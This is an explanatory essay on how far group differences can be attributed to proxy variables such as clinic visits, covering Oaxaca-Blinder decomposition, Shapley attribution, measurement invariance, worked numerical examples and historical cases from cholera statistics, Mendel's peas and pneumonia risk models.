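# Explaining Group Differences with a Proxy Variable: When the Explanation Can Be Trusted

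## What it means to explain a group difference with a proxy

Two groups of people often differ on average in an outcome such as pay, exam marks or survival after surgery. Economists, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers use statistical methods to attribute parts of such a difference to features that a dataset records, such as schooling, age or blood pressure. They usually report the finding in a form like "differences in schooling explain 60% of the pay gap". Such a finding is harder to interpret when the feature matters mainly because it stands in for something the dataset does not contain.

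The group gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. For the gender wage gap, IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* subtracts the average female wage from the average male wage. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one, called the missing variable. An external measurement is data from outside the dataset that records the missing variable for at least some of the people.

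Suppose used cars from one dealer cost their buyers £300 more in first-year repairs, on average, than cars from another. The £300 is the group gap. The sales records list each car's mileage but not its engine wear, so a buyer who wants to know why the bills differ will look at mileage. Mileage is the proxy, and engine wear is the missing variable. If a mechanic opened up thirty of the cars, her notes on their engines would be an external measurement. Mileage is a decent proxy, though a car driven mostly on motorways may have little engine wear at 80,000 miles, while a former taxi with the same mileage is nearly worn out.

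Data about people contain many proxies. In emergency medicine, for example, a patient's type of insurance can stand for socioeconomic status, and arrival by ambulance can stand for access to health care (*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, 2026). The number of times a person visits a clinic in a year is harder to interpret, because it can reflect both how sick the person is and whether they have the time, the money or insurance, and a clinic within reach. *Determinants of Outpatient Physician Visits and Hospitalizations in Bulgaria* found both influences. People on lower incomes made more visits, which the study attributed to poorer health and low financial barriers, while people who lacked time because of other commitments made fewer visits to specialists.

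Some researchers treat the use of care as a measure of access to it. *Usual source of care and access to care in the US* counted visits to offices and clinics as part of its measure of access, and *Socioeconomic inequalities in access to maternal healthcare in South-Asian countries* notes that studies of developing countries frequently use the care people receive as a proxy for the care they could get. So a high count of visits may mean that a group is in poor health or that it has good access to doctors.

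### Splitting the gap

A decomposition splits a group gap into a part credited to differences in features and a remainder. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of the standard method in 1955 for comparing rates, such as the death rates of two populations with different age structures. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression-based versions in 1973 without knowing of hers. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one. The two give identical numbers when the outcome is yes or no, the features are categories, and the analyst fits an ordinary least-squares regression. The name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder" spread mostly after 2020 and is now common, though Oaxaca and Sierminska are wary of it.

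The formula is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose that in each group a straight line relates clinic visits to the outcome. Group A's line has intercept a and slope s, and group B's has intercept b and slope t. The slope is the number of points by which the outcome rises, on average, with each additional visit. Let m be the average number of visits in group A and n the average in group B. A least-squares line always passes through the averages, so the average outcome is a + s·m in group A and b + t·n in group B, which gives

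gap = (a + s·m) − (b + t·n).

The next step is to add and subtract an average that nobody has observed. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, do this for wages, with the wage that one group would have earned under the other group's pay structure. Here the counterfactual average is the outcome that group A would have with its own visits but group B's line, or b + t·m. Putting it in and regrouping the terms gives

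gap = t·(m − n) + [(a − b) + (s − t)·m].

The term before the bracket, the difference in average visits times the slope, is the explained part. The bracket is the unexplained part, and it collects every difference between the two lines. With several features the explained part becomes a sum, with one such product for each feature. (An analyst could equally have used group A's slope, and where the slopes differ that choice affects the answer.)

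*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) illustrates the method with two hospitals, H and K. Patients die more often at H. If H's patients arrive with higher blood pressure and other risk factors, that contributes to the explained part of the difference. If patients with the same risk factors fare worse at H than at K, that contributes to the unexplained part, and a data scientist may begin to suspect the care at H.

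*Decomposing mental health inequities*, which decomposes ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, describes two sources of the unexplained component: the same characteristic may go with different outcomes in different groups, and unobserved factors also contribute. Wage studies have sometimes called this component "discrimination", as Fortin's chapter records, despite a long-standing warning against doing so. The explained component gets less scrutiny, but a missing variable can affect it just as easily if one of the features in the formula is a proxy for that variable.

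### Eighty per cent explained

In an invented example, group A averages 6 clinic visits a year and group B averages 4. In both groups, each additional visit goes with 2 more points on an outcome score, and group A's average score is 5 points higher than group B's.

The explained part is 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 points, so visits "explain" 4/5, or 80%, of the 5-point group gap. Because the slopes are equal, using either group's line gives the same result. The remaining point is the difference in intercepts, meaning that among people with the same number of visits, group A scores 1 point higher on average than group B.

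An analyst could do every step correctly and report this honestly, but the percentage would be the same whether the visits tracked illness, access to care or a mix of the two.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Machine-learning researchers make similar statements using feature attribution, which scores how much a feature contributes to a model's predictions or to a gap. A model here is a fitted rule that turns a person's recorded features into a prediction. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the features are the players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, adds one person's features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes with each. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's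 changes. Suppose a model uses visits and age, and its prediction for a patient is 10 points above average. If visits add 7 points when added before age and 5 when added after it, their Shapley value is 6, and age gets the other 4.

The method leaves some choices open, mainly what to give the model in place of a feature that has not yet been added. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions.

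For a linear model, Shapley values are closely linked to the decomposition. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for one common version, in which a feature's score is its slope times the person's value minus the average value, or slope × (value − average). Suppose a model adds 2 points per visit, and the overall average number of visits is v. The score for visits then averages 2 × (6 − v) in group A and 2 × (4 − v) in group B. The difference is 4 points for any v, which equals the explained part.

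Quintero and colleagues object that attribution methods of this kind describe variation within a single population, where the relation between features and outcome is fixed, whereas two groups may differ in that relation. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, has since built a method that meets the objection. It counts the switch from one group's model to the other's as a separate contribution to the difference, alongside the switches of the individual features. With linear models, it reduces to the older decomposition, using a slope halfway between the two groups' slopes. Koh illustrates the method by splitting the difference in average body mass index between British and American men aged 30 to 70, with gut microbes as the features. The method allows for curved and interacting relationships, but it doesn't solve the problem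 of proxies, because a more flexible model of clinic visits still doesn't model what the visits stand in for.

### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "Visits explain 80% of the gap" can be a claim about a model, about a pattern in the data, or about why the groups actually differ. People who disagree about whether such a sentence is true are often discussing different claims.

Taken as a claim about a model, it means that the fitted rule multiplies visits by 2, so its predictions for the two groups differ by 4 points because of visits. Anyone with the model can check this without knowing what a visit stands for. Much of the field of explainable AI, which develops methods for making the behaviour of models understandable, uses "explanation" in this sense. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes in its glossary that "explanation" in that literature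 generally refers to how a model works, "not how the world works".

As a claim about the data, the sentence means that people with more visits tend to have higher scores, that group A has more visits, and that these two facts together correspond to 4 of the 5 points. Fortin and colleagues describe quantifying contributions "in an accounting sense". The claim can be true of a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using a US health survey of 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value gave body mass index a score of zero because the model did not use it. Another version gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference.

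Most readers want the claim about the world, which is that the groups differ in the outcome because they differ in visits, or in whatever the visits stand for. If visits themselves are the cause, cutting group A's visits from 6 to 4 would shrink the gap from 5 points to 1. But cutting visits would be bad advice for people who go to the clinic because they are ill. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating the causal importance of features, describes three simple ways a feature can be associated with an outcome without affecting it. The two may have a common cause, as when illness leads to both the visits and the bad score. The outcome may cause the feature, as when a bad score sends people to the doctor. Or the outcome and something else may jointly cause the feature, as when visits depend on both the score and the distance to the clinic.

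The decomposition cannot distinguish between these arrangements, and Fortin and colleagues say that its results do not generally have a causal interpretation. They can have one under further conditions, which the decomposition itself does not supply. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses some of these conditions for interventions that would change the distribution of the explanatory variables. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general point by comparing definitions of an unimportant feature. Such a feature may leave the fitted function unchanged, be statistically unrelated to the outcome, add nothing to predictive accuracy, or have no causal effect. The paper gives conditions under which such definitions agree and counterexamples where they differ.

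A proxy adds a step that is easy to miss, the inference from the proxy to what it stands for. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She uses school grades from Portugal as proxies for the skills. Her regression finds that each additional point in Portuguese is associated with an additional 0.77 of a point in mathematics, and she may conclude that the two skills are strongly related. But the 0.77 describes the relationship between grades, and it applies to the skills only to the extent that grades track skill, which her regression cannot test. Someone who goes from "visits explain the gap" to "group A is sicker" makes the same step, and also has to infer a cause from an association.

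### The question and four answers

Can we trust the claim that visits explain the difference between groups A and B if nobody has measured what visits are a proxy for?

Some argue that nobody can trust the explanation until someone measures the missing variable, because very different underlying situations can produce the same data. Defenders of the explanation reply that it is correct as a claim about the model and is wrong only when readers take it as a claim about the world. Others think explicit assumptions and bounds on how much the missing variable could matter can sometimes replace a measurement. A final group doubts that measuring the variable would solve the problem, because an external measurement is also a proxy. For instance, a medical diagnosis records illness only in people who managed to see a doctor.

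## The case that the missing variable must be measured

An analyst with the clinic data has each person's group, number of visits and outcome score. She has calculated the averages, the slopes and the 80% correctly. The argument for measuring illness is that she could have exactly the same data whether differences in illness account for 4 of the 5 points between the groups, none of them, or all 5. If so, she can't determine which is true from these data alone.

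### Three situations with the same data

The argument depends on whether such worlds exist, which a reader can check by hand. Suppose that visits in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1, and that scores scatter around each group's line with a variance of 3. Real visits are whole numbers, but treating them as continuous simplifies the arithmetic. As before, the averages are 6 visits in group A and 4 in group B, each additional visit goes with 2 more points, and group A's average score is 5 points higher. When everything is normal, the averages, the variances and the covariance (a measure of how far visits and scores vary together) describe each group's data completely. If two situations have the same values for all of these, no one can tell them apart using only visits and scores.

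The missing variable is illness, on a scale where one more unit brings one more visit on average.

Suppose everybody makes exactly as many visits as their illness calls for. Average illness is 6 in group A and 4 in group B, and each unit of illness goes with 2 points. Illness therefore explains 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 points of the 5-point gap between the groups. The remaining point is the difference between equally ill people in the two groups.

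**Shifted count.** In group A, each person's number of visits equals their level of illness. People in group B make 2 fewer visits than equally ill people in group A, perhaps because their clinic is far away. Group B averages 4 visits, so its average illness is 4 + 2 = 6, the same as group A's. Within each group, each unit of illness still brings one more visit and 2 more points, so illness explains 2 × (6 − 6) = 0 of the 5 points between the groups. For example, a person with an illness of 6 makes 6 visits in group A but 4 in group B. Those 2 visits account for 4 points and the difference in intercepts adds 1, so equally ill people in the two groups differ by the full 5 points.

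Suppose visits are a noisy count of illness, equal to illness plus an error that averages zero and behaves the same way in both groups. The error arises because, for example, one person goes in for every cold and another puts it off. Reliability is the share of the within-group variance in visits that comes from illness. Let the variance of illness be 0.8 and that of the error 0.2, so that reliability is 0.8. People with one visit more than their group's average are then, on average, only 0.8 units more ill than their group, because part of the extra visit is error. The slope of 2 points per visit is therefore 0.8 times the slope on illness, so the slope on illness is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. Average illness is still 6 and 4, so illness explains 2.5 × (6 − 4) = 5 points, which is the whole difference between the groups.

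That leaves nothing for the 1-point difference between people with equal visits. The analyst still sees one because the best guess of a person's illness depends on their group as well as their visits. For example, two people might have 5 visits each. The one in group A is one visit below the group's average, so the best guess of their illness is 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. The one in group B is one visit above the group's average, so the best guess is 4 + 0.8 = 4.8. The guesses differ by 0.4 units of illness, which at 2.5 points per unit makes 1 point.

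| | Average illness, A and B | Points per unit of illness | Points that illness explains | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 6 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Shifted count | 6 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Noisy count | 6 and 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

The variances and covariances have to match too. With an exact count, the variance of the scores in each group is 2² × 1 + 3 = 7, and the covariance of visits and scores is 2 × 1 = 2. A shift changes neither, because it moves everyone in group B by the same amount. With a noisy count, if scores vary around the value predicted by illness with a variance of 2, their total variance is 2.5² × 0.8 + 2 = 7 and the covariance is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, so the data are the same in all three cases.

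Noise in visits and a group shift can also occur together. If the reliability is r and group B makes d fewer visits at equal illness, illness explains (2 ÷ r) × (2 − d) points of the group gap. With a reliability of 0.8 and a shift of one visit, illness explains 2.5 points, or half the gap. The data rule out values of r below about 0.57, because the noise in visits alone would then make the scores vary more than they do, but the data don't limit d.

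### Noise and shift

Psychologists have long worried about whether a difference in test scores reflects a difference in the thing the test measures. Borsboom points out in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* that this question arises in many fields, and that the most heated version concerns IQ scores and ethnic groups in the United States. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to researchers who study the fairness of computer systems, most of whom had no training in it. They distinguish a construct, an idea such as socioeconomic status that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the quantity an analyst records or calculates in its place. A measurement model is a set of assumptions about how the construct produces that quantity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its operationalization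 as the same, and so never examine those assumptions.

One such assumption has a name. Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same value of the missing variable have the same distribution of proxy values whatever their group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. In the clinic's terms it is

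F(visits | illness, group) = F(visits | illness),

where F is the distribution of visits among people with a given illness. Once the illness is fixed, adding the person's group must change nothing. Another way to put it, from *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, is that the group may affect the proxy only through the missing variable.

The shifted count breaks this condition, because at an illness of 6, people in group A make 6 visits and people in group B make 4. The exact count satisfies it, and so does the noisy count, because its errors follow the same distribution in both groups. Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. It isn't sufficient for a decomposition, since the noisy count satisfies it and the 80% is still wrong as a figure for illness. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives two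 theorems on when groups can have different intercepts even though the tests measure the same thing in both. An intercept difference like the clinic's 1 point therefore doesn't prove that visits mean different things in the two groups.

So a proxy can mislead both through noise that is the same for everyone and through a shift that depends on the group.

Noise can distort a comparison between groups even when it is the same for everyone, though people tend to assume that equal errors are fair. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied this case with infinite data, the same true relationship in both groups and the same noise for every individual. A linear regression that includes group membership still gives it a weight. With a single feature, the weight is the noise's share of the variance times the true slope times the difference in averages.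 For the clinic, that is 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 1 point, the same as in the example of the two people with 5 visits. Khani and Liang then added artificial noise to real records of crime rates, law students' grades and secondary-school grades. Where the groups had different averages, the weight on group membership grew with the noise.

Research on the gap in test scores between Black and white children in the United States provides a real example of a noisy proxy. Analysts often compare children whose families have the same current income, but one year's income is only a rough guide to a family's long-run income, which economists call permanent income. Rothstein and Wozny (2013), in *Permanent Income and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, used a second dataset to estimate how the two are related. Current income explained only about half as much of the gap as permanent income did. In the one-feature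 formula, a reliability of about 0.5 would produce this result if the noise were the same in both groups. When they added permanent income to the control variables of a well-known earlier study, the unexplained gap in third grade fell to less than half its former size. An analyst who had only current income would therefore have attributed far too little of the gap to family resources, and a reader who attributed the rest to something else about the groups would have been largely mistaken.

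As an example of a shift, Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more, so the listed heights exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Their more serious example is the use of health-care costs as a proxy for health-care needs. Costs reflect a patient's access to care as well as their health, so two equally ill patients with unequal access will run up different costs, which shifts costs in the same way as the count of visits.

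The two errors can bias the estimate in opposite directions. In the clinic example, noise lowers the 80% estimate and the shift raises it, so an analyst who suspects that her proxy is imperfect doesn't know whether the true figure is higher or lower.

### Why more data or a better model does not help

A larger sample doesn't help distinguish the three situations, because each group's slope is 2 points per visit in all of them. Increasing each group from 300 people to 30,000 only makes the estimate of that slope more precise, reducing its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from about 0.1 point to about 0.01.

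McCormick (2026) proves the general result in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models*. Suppose two accounts produce the same data but give different answers to a question. Then any rule for answering the question from the data will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two accounts, however large the sample. Because the data have the same distribution under both accounts, the rule gives any particular answer equally often under both. The two answers exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and the rule must give at least one of them no more than half the time, even when it is correct. With three situations and three answers, as at the clinic, the same reasoning gives a worst-case error rate of at least two in three.

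A better model would have the same problem. The best possible prediction of a score from visits and group is the straight line the analyst already has, and it is the same line in all three situations. A neural network trained on the same columns could at most learn that line. Training many models to see whether they agree would not help either, because they would all agree. McCormick makes this point about ensembles (collections of models whose spread is used to gauge uncertainty). The analyst is unsure what produced the data, and the spread only measures uncertainty about predictions.

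Adding more proxies is not enough in itself, though more columns are more promising because one of them might be close to the missing variable. McCormick calls the distance between the recorded data and whatever generated them a "proxy gap" when different hidden mechanisms, or different ways of recording them, would yield the same data. Two propositions show that the gap remains under favourable conditions.

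Under Proposition 1, the proxies come in blocks, each block depends on a single hidden variable, and the recording loses no information. Even then, the data determine each hidden variable only up to a change of scale, which need not be linear. If the blocks are unlabeled, the data also don't determine which hidden variable is which. In McCormick's example, either a variable or its logarithm can serve as the hidden variable, if the rule that turns it into recorded values changes to match. At the clinic, an increase from 4 visits to 6 could stand for a slight worsening of illness or a steep one. Proposition 2 adds noise that is independent from block to block, and the same ambiguity remains.

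These propositions can't be relied on for the three clinic situations. They concern relabellings that apply to everyone alike, and their favourable conditions exclude a recording rule that depends on a person's group, which is what makes the shifted count so damaging. Only the result about error rates applies to the clinic, because it requires just two accounts that fit the same data but give different answers, and the clinic example has three.

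### Bad air

McCormick offers a historical warning in the miasma theory, which held that epidemic diseases spread through foul air. Its supporters had good proxies, since outbreaks did tend to occur alongside smells, damp ground, crowding and nearby sewers. Cleaning up towns to improve the air also often improved people's health.

William Farr's cholera statistics show how strong this kind of evidence could be. Farr, who worked at England's General Register Office, sorted London's districts by their height above the Thames and found that the death rate in the epidemic of 1848–49 was inversely proportional to a district's elevation in feet plus 12.8. *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001) reports that the formula gave 174 deaths per 10,000 people at the high-water mark, 34 at 50 feet and 6 at 350 feet, while the observed figures were 177,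 34 and 7. These figures fit Farr's theory of the cause, as he thought that vapours from rotting matter were thickest by the river and thinned out with height.

The pattern also held in new data. *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, a note from 1855, reported that the 1854 epidemic had followed the elevation rule so closely that an insurer could have used the rule to set prices in 1849. Cover of £1,000 would have cost £12 for a person living below 20 feet and £2 for one living above 100. A modern analyst would call this a successful out-of-sample test of elevation as a predictor of cholera deaths. But contaminated water could have produced the same pattern, because the districts with the most deaths were low-lying and also drew their water from furthest down the Thames.

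Better evidence came from records of which water people drank. In 1853 Farr's office asked the water companies where they got their water. In parts of south London, two companies competed for customers on the same streets, and one had moved its intake upstream, away from most of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow, who believed that people caught cholera by swallowing it, compared deaths among the two companies' customers. His calculation had a major flaw because it included all their customers, not just those on the shared streets, but the difference in deaths was large and Farr took it seriously. In the epidemic of 1866, Farr traced a cluster of deaths in east London to a company's contaminated reservoir, and he came to see water as a far more important carrier than air.

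This example supports measurement less clearly than it seems to. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* partly blames the official figures, which before 1853 tracked only what believers in bad air thought important. Yet Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, found that water supply was among the eight explanatory variables Farr had published for 38 districts in 1852. When they ran a logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes such as death) on his numbers, elevation was no longer the most important variable. They conclude that the method would have changed his mind. If so, a better model of existing data would have helped a great deal, because the data already included a variable close to the missing one.

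Farr had seen that column, though, and had noticed that deaths were highest where the water was foulest. He was confident he could explain why. Eyler recounts that Farr considered sewage in the river one more source of vapours, and that he even used estimates of how much water evaporated from the Thames. A regression coefficient on water supply could not have shown whether people were drinking the poison or breathing it. The comparison in south London did not settle that either, and Farr changed his mind only gradually, as biologists' ideas about contagion also changed.

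### Mendel's peas

McCormick also gives an example, a simulation based on Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Mendel crossed plants with round yellow seeds and plants with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other. The second generation has a ratio of 9:3:3:1, with round yellow the most common type and wrinkled green the rarest. The visible traits are proxies for the missing variable, the hereditary factors that a plant carries.

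In Mendel's account, each plant inherits one factor per trait from each parent, round and yellow are dominant, and the two traits are passed on independently. McCormick compares this with a deliberately silly rival that has no inheritance, in which two weighted coins determine every seed's shape and colour. One coin gives round with probability 3/4, and the other gives yellow with probability 3/4. The chance of round yellow is then 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, the two mixed types have 3/16 each, and wrinkled green has 1/16. Mendel's account predicts exactly the same proportions, so even 6 million simulated offspring, instead of the 6,000 used, would not be evidence for one account over the other.

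The two accounts make different predictions for a testcross, in which a first-generation round yellow plant mates with a wrinkled green one. Mendel's rule gives each of the four types a probability of 1/4, whereas the coins still give 9:3:3:1. McCormick's second dataset has 1,200 offspring from each of four kinds of cross: the original one, the testcross and two that each test a single trait. Each offspring is labeled with the cross that produced it. The coin account cannot fit all four kinds of cross at once.

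He then trained 60 small neural networks on each dataset, differing only in their random starting points, and had them predict the offspring of a testcross. The networks trained without the labels and extra crosses gave round yellow nearly half the probability on average. Among those that predicted best on held-out data, a network's four probabilities differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095 on average. With the labels and extra crosses, this difference fell to 0.029, and the average prediction was within about a percentage point of 1/4 for each type.

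The network result is weaker evidence than the comparison with the coins. The first set of networks had never seen a testcross in training, so it is no surprise that they did badly on testcrosses and differed from one another. The second dataset adds both labels and new crosses, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The comparison with the coins has neither problem, because the coins fit the original counts perfectly and are still wrong.

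### Whether only a measurement will do

The pea example is awkward for anyone who insists on measuring the missing variable. Mendel never saw a hereditary factor. A new cross ruled out the coins because the two accounts predicted different outcomes for it.

McCormick accepts this, so he demands less than the position he seems to support would require. In his view, a researcher who claims to have found a mechanism must do at least one of three things: clearly state the assumptions that make the question answerable, provide a test that separates the rival accounts, or report all the accounts that survive. An analyst at the clinic could do any of these without measuring illness.

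She could state her assumptions that equally ill people make the same number of visits on average in both groups, and that the reliability of visits is 0.8. Illness then explains all 5 points, and a reader who rejects either assumption knows what to dispute. Or she could look for a test, such as the council starting a free bus to group B's clinic. If distance was keeping people away, group B's visits should rise from 4 towards 6 with no change in anyone's health. If visits already matched illness, they should stay the same. Unchanged visits would not fully validate the proxy, though, since the barrier might be cost or opening hours. If she can neither defend the assumptions nor find a test, she could report that illness may explain none, some or all of the gap, depending on how each group uses the clinic.

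A preference for simplicity is itself an assumption. McCormick holds that if she chooses the exact count because it is the simplest explanation, she must declare that assumption and say which alternatives remain without it.

Someone who favours measurement can answer that these substitutes all draw on something outside the dataset. The most convincing source for the figure of 0.8 would be a study that compared visits with medical examinations. If nobody can support an assumption, the analyst's finding remains conditional on it, and the full list of surviving accounts may be too wide to be useful. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that visits and scores alone cannot show that illness explains the gap, and that the extra support has to come from outside them. A second proxy, or a calculation of how large a shift would overturn the finding, may sometimes provide that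 support without an external measurement.

McCormick also limits his standard to claims of a general mechanism, one that would still hold if somebody intervened, and he grants that much useful science proceeds on partial evidence. An analyst who reports only that two extra visits correspond to a 4-point difference on her fitted line has not claimed to have found such a mechanism.

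## The case that the explanation is sound as a statement about the model

An analyst who claims only that much can defend her statement without knowing what a visit stands for. She can test it by taking a patient in group B with 4 visits, changing that entry to 6, leaving the other entries alone and running the model again. The predicted score goes up by 4 points. The fitted line is the same whether visits are an exact, a shifted or a noisy count of illness. That was a serious problem for claims about illness, but it doesn't affect her claim about the line, because the increase is 4 points in all three situations.

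Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives a general form of this check, which Anupam Datta and colleagues devised. Write m(x, p) for the model's prediction when the feature of interest has the value p and the other features have the values x. The feature has influence on the model if

m(x, p) ≠ m(x, p′)

for at least one set of values x and one pair of values p and p′. Anyone who can run the model can look for such a pair.

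The check is causal only in a narrow sense. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. A bad score may send people to the clinic, or illness may cause both the score and the visits, but they point out that the calculation requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output. The analyst can change someone's visit count from 4 to 6 and learn how the model's output changes, without any view on what would have happened if that person had really gone twice more.

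### Four senses of irrelevance

The claim that visits matter can mean that the model uses them, but it can also mean other things. Raskutti and colleagues separate these meanings by defining when a feature does not matter.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the prediction. Statistical irrelevance concerns the data and has two forms. A feature is marginally irrelevant if knowing it tells you nothing about the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it tells you nothing more once you know all the other features. A feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model without it has the same average error as the best model with it. A feature is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it would not change the distribution of outcomes.

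One of their examples can be adapted to the clinic. Suppose the dataset has two columns for visits, one from the clinic's records and one from the insurer's, and the two always agree. A model gives each column 1 point per visit, so each visit still adds 2 points in total.

| Sense | Does the clinic's column matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Yes | Raising it by 2 and leaving the insurer's column alone raises the prediction by 2 points |
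| Statistical, marginal | Yes | People with higher counts tend to have higher scores |
| Statistical, conditional | No | The insurer's column already contains the same number |
| Risk-based | No | A model with only the insurer's column predicts just as well |
| Causal | Unknown | The data do not show what extra visits would do to a person's score |

The model therefore uses the clinic's column even though the column adds nothing. Which columns a model uses depends partly on arbitrary choices made in fitting it. Another analyst could put all 2 points on the insurer's column and get the same prediction for every patient, and the clinic's column would then be functionally irrelevant as well.

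A feature can also affect the real outcome without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose a free bus increases visits, and more visits raise scores. If a model already includes the number of visits, adding who could take the bus would not improve its predictions, so the model may give the bus no weight. Raskutti and colleagues analyse a chain of this form and find that the first variable is causally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. It would be correct to explain that the model does not use bus access, but this would be a poor reason for the council to cancel the service.

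The risk-based sense depends on the kind of model as well as on the data. A column of squared ages adds no information to a column of ages. But if the outcome depends on the square of age, a linear model will predict worse without the squared ages.

Marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent under some conditions, such as when an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random. Nobody assigns clinic visits at random, so the analyst can't infer one from the other on that basis.

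### True to the model or true to the data

Duplicate columns were also central to a dispute around 2020 about which values a Shapley calculation should give the model for features not yet added. The interventional version draws these values from the whole population, regardless of the features already added. The observational version draws them from people who have the same values for those features.

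Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features that are each 0 or 1 and always agree, and a model that returns the first. Half the people have a 1, so the average prediction is 1/2. For a person with a 1 in both, the prediction is 1, which leaves 1/2 to share between the features. In the observational version, adding the second feature before the first raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1, because the first feature must then also be 1. Adding it after the first changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of 1/2 and 0, or 1/4, the same as the first feature's, although the model doesn't use it. In the interventional version, the second feature gets 0 and the first gets the full 1/2.

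Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional version is the right one. This conflicted with the justification for SHAP, a software package for computing these scores. Its creators had justified it with the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from changing the approximation to match the observational version more closely.

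The interventional version also has a drawback. It ignores how features are related, so it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a patient with 6 visits in the clinic's records and 4 in the insurer's. The model was trained on nobody like that, so its predictions for such people may be arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the purpose, and ran an experiment for each option. In the first, they trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their population averages, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. That ranking is more useful to an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change, because the question is about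 the bank's model.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational version found more of the 40 genes than the interventional version did, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. The interventional version also found more of them when the lasso was replaced with a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes.

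Neither experiment tests an explanation that depends on a missing variable. The loan result is almost true by definition, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. In the gene experiment, all 40 causes were columns in the dataset. The clinic's data has no column for illness, so no method of dividing credit among the columns can assign any to illness.

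### Asthma and pneumonia

A large project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, according to one of these rules, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

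The rule described a real pattern. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma was a proxy for intensive care, so a hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that protected them.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned.

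Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, none of which recorded intensive care. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each part. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, and again asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

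They also trained a model on a second, much larger dataset to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of leaving. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with so many visits were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week. A very high count was therefore a sign of good access to regular care, even though a few visits were a sign of trouble.

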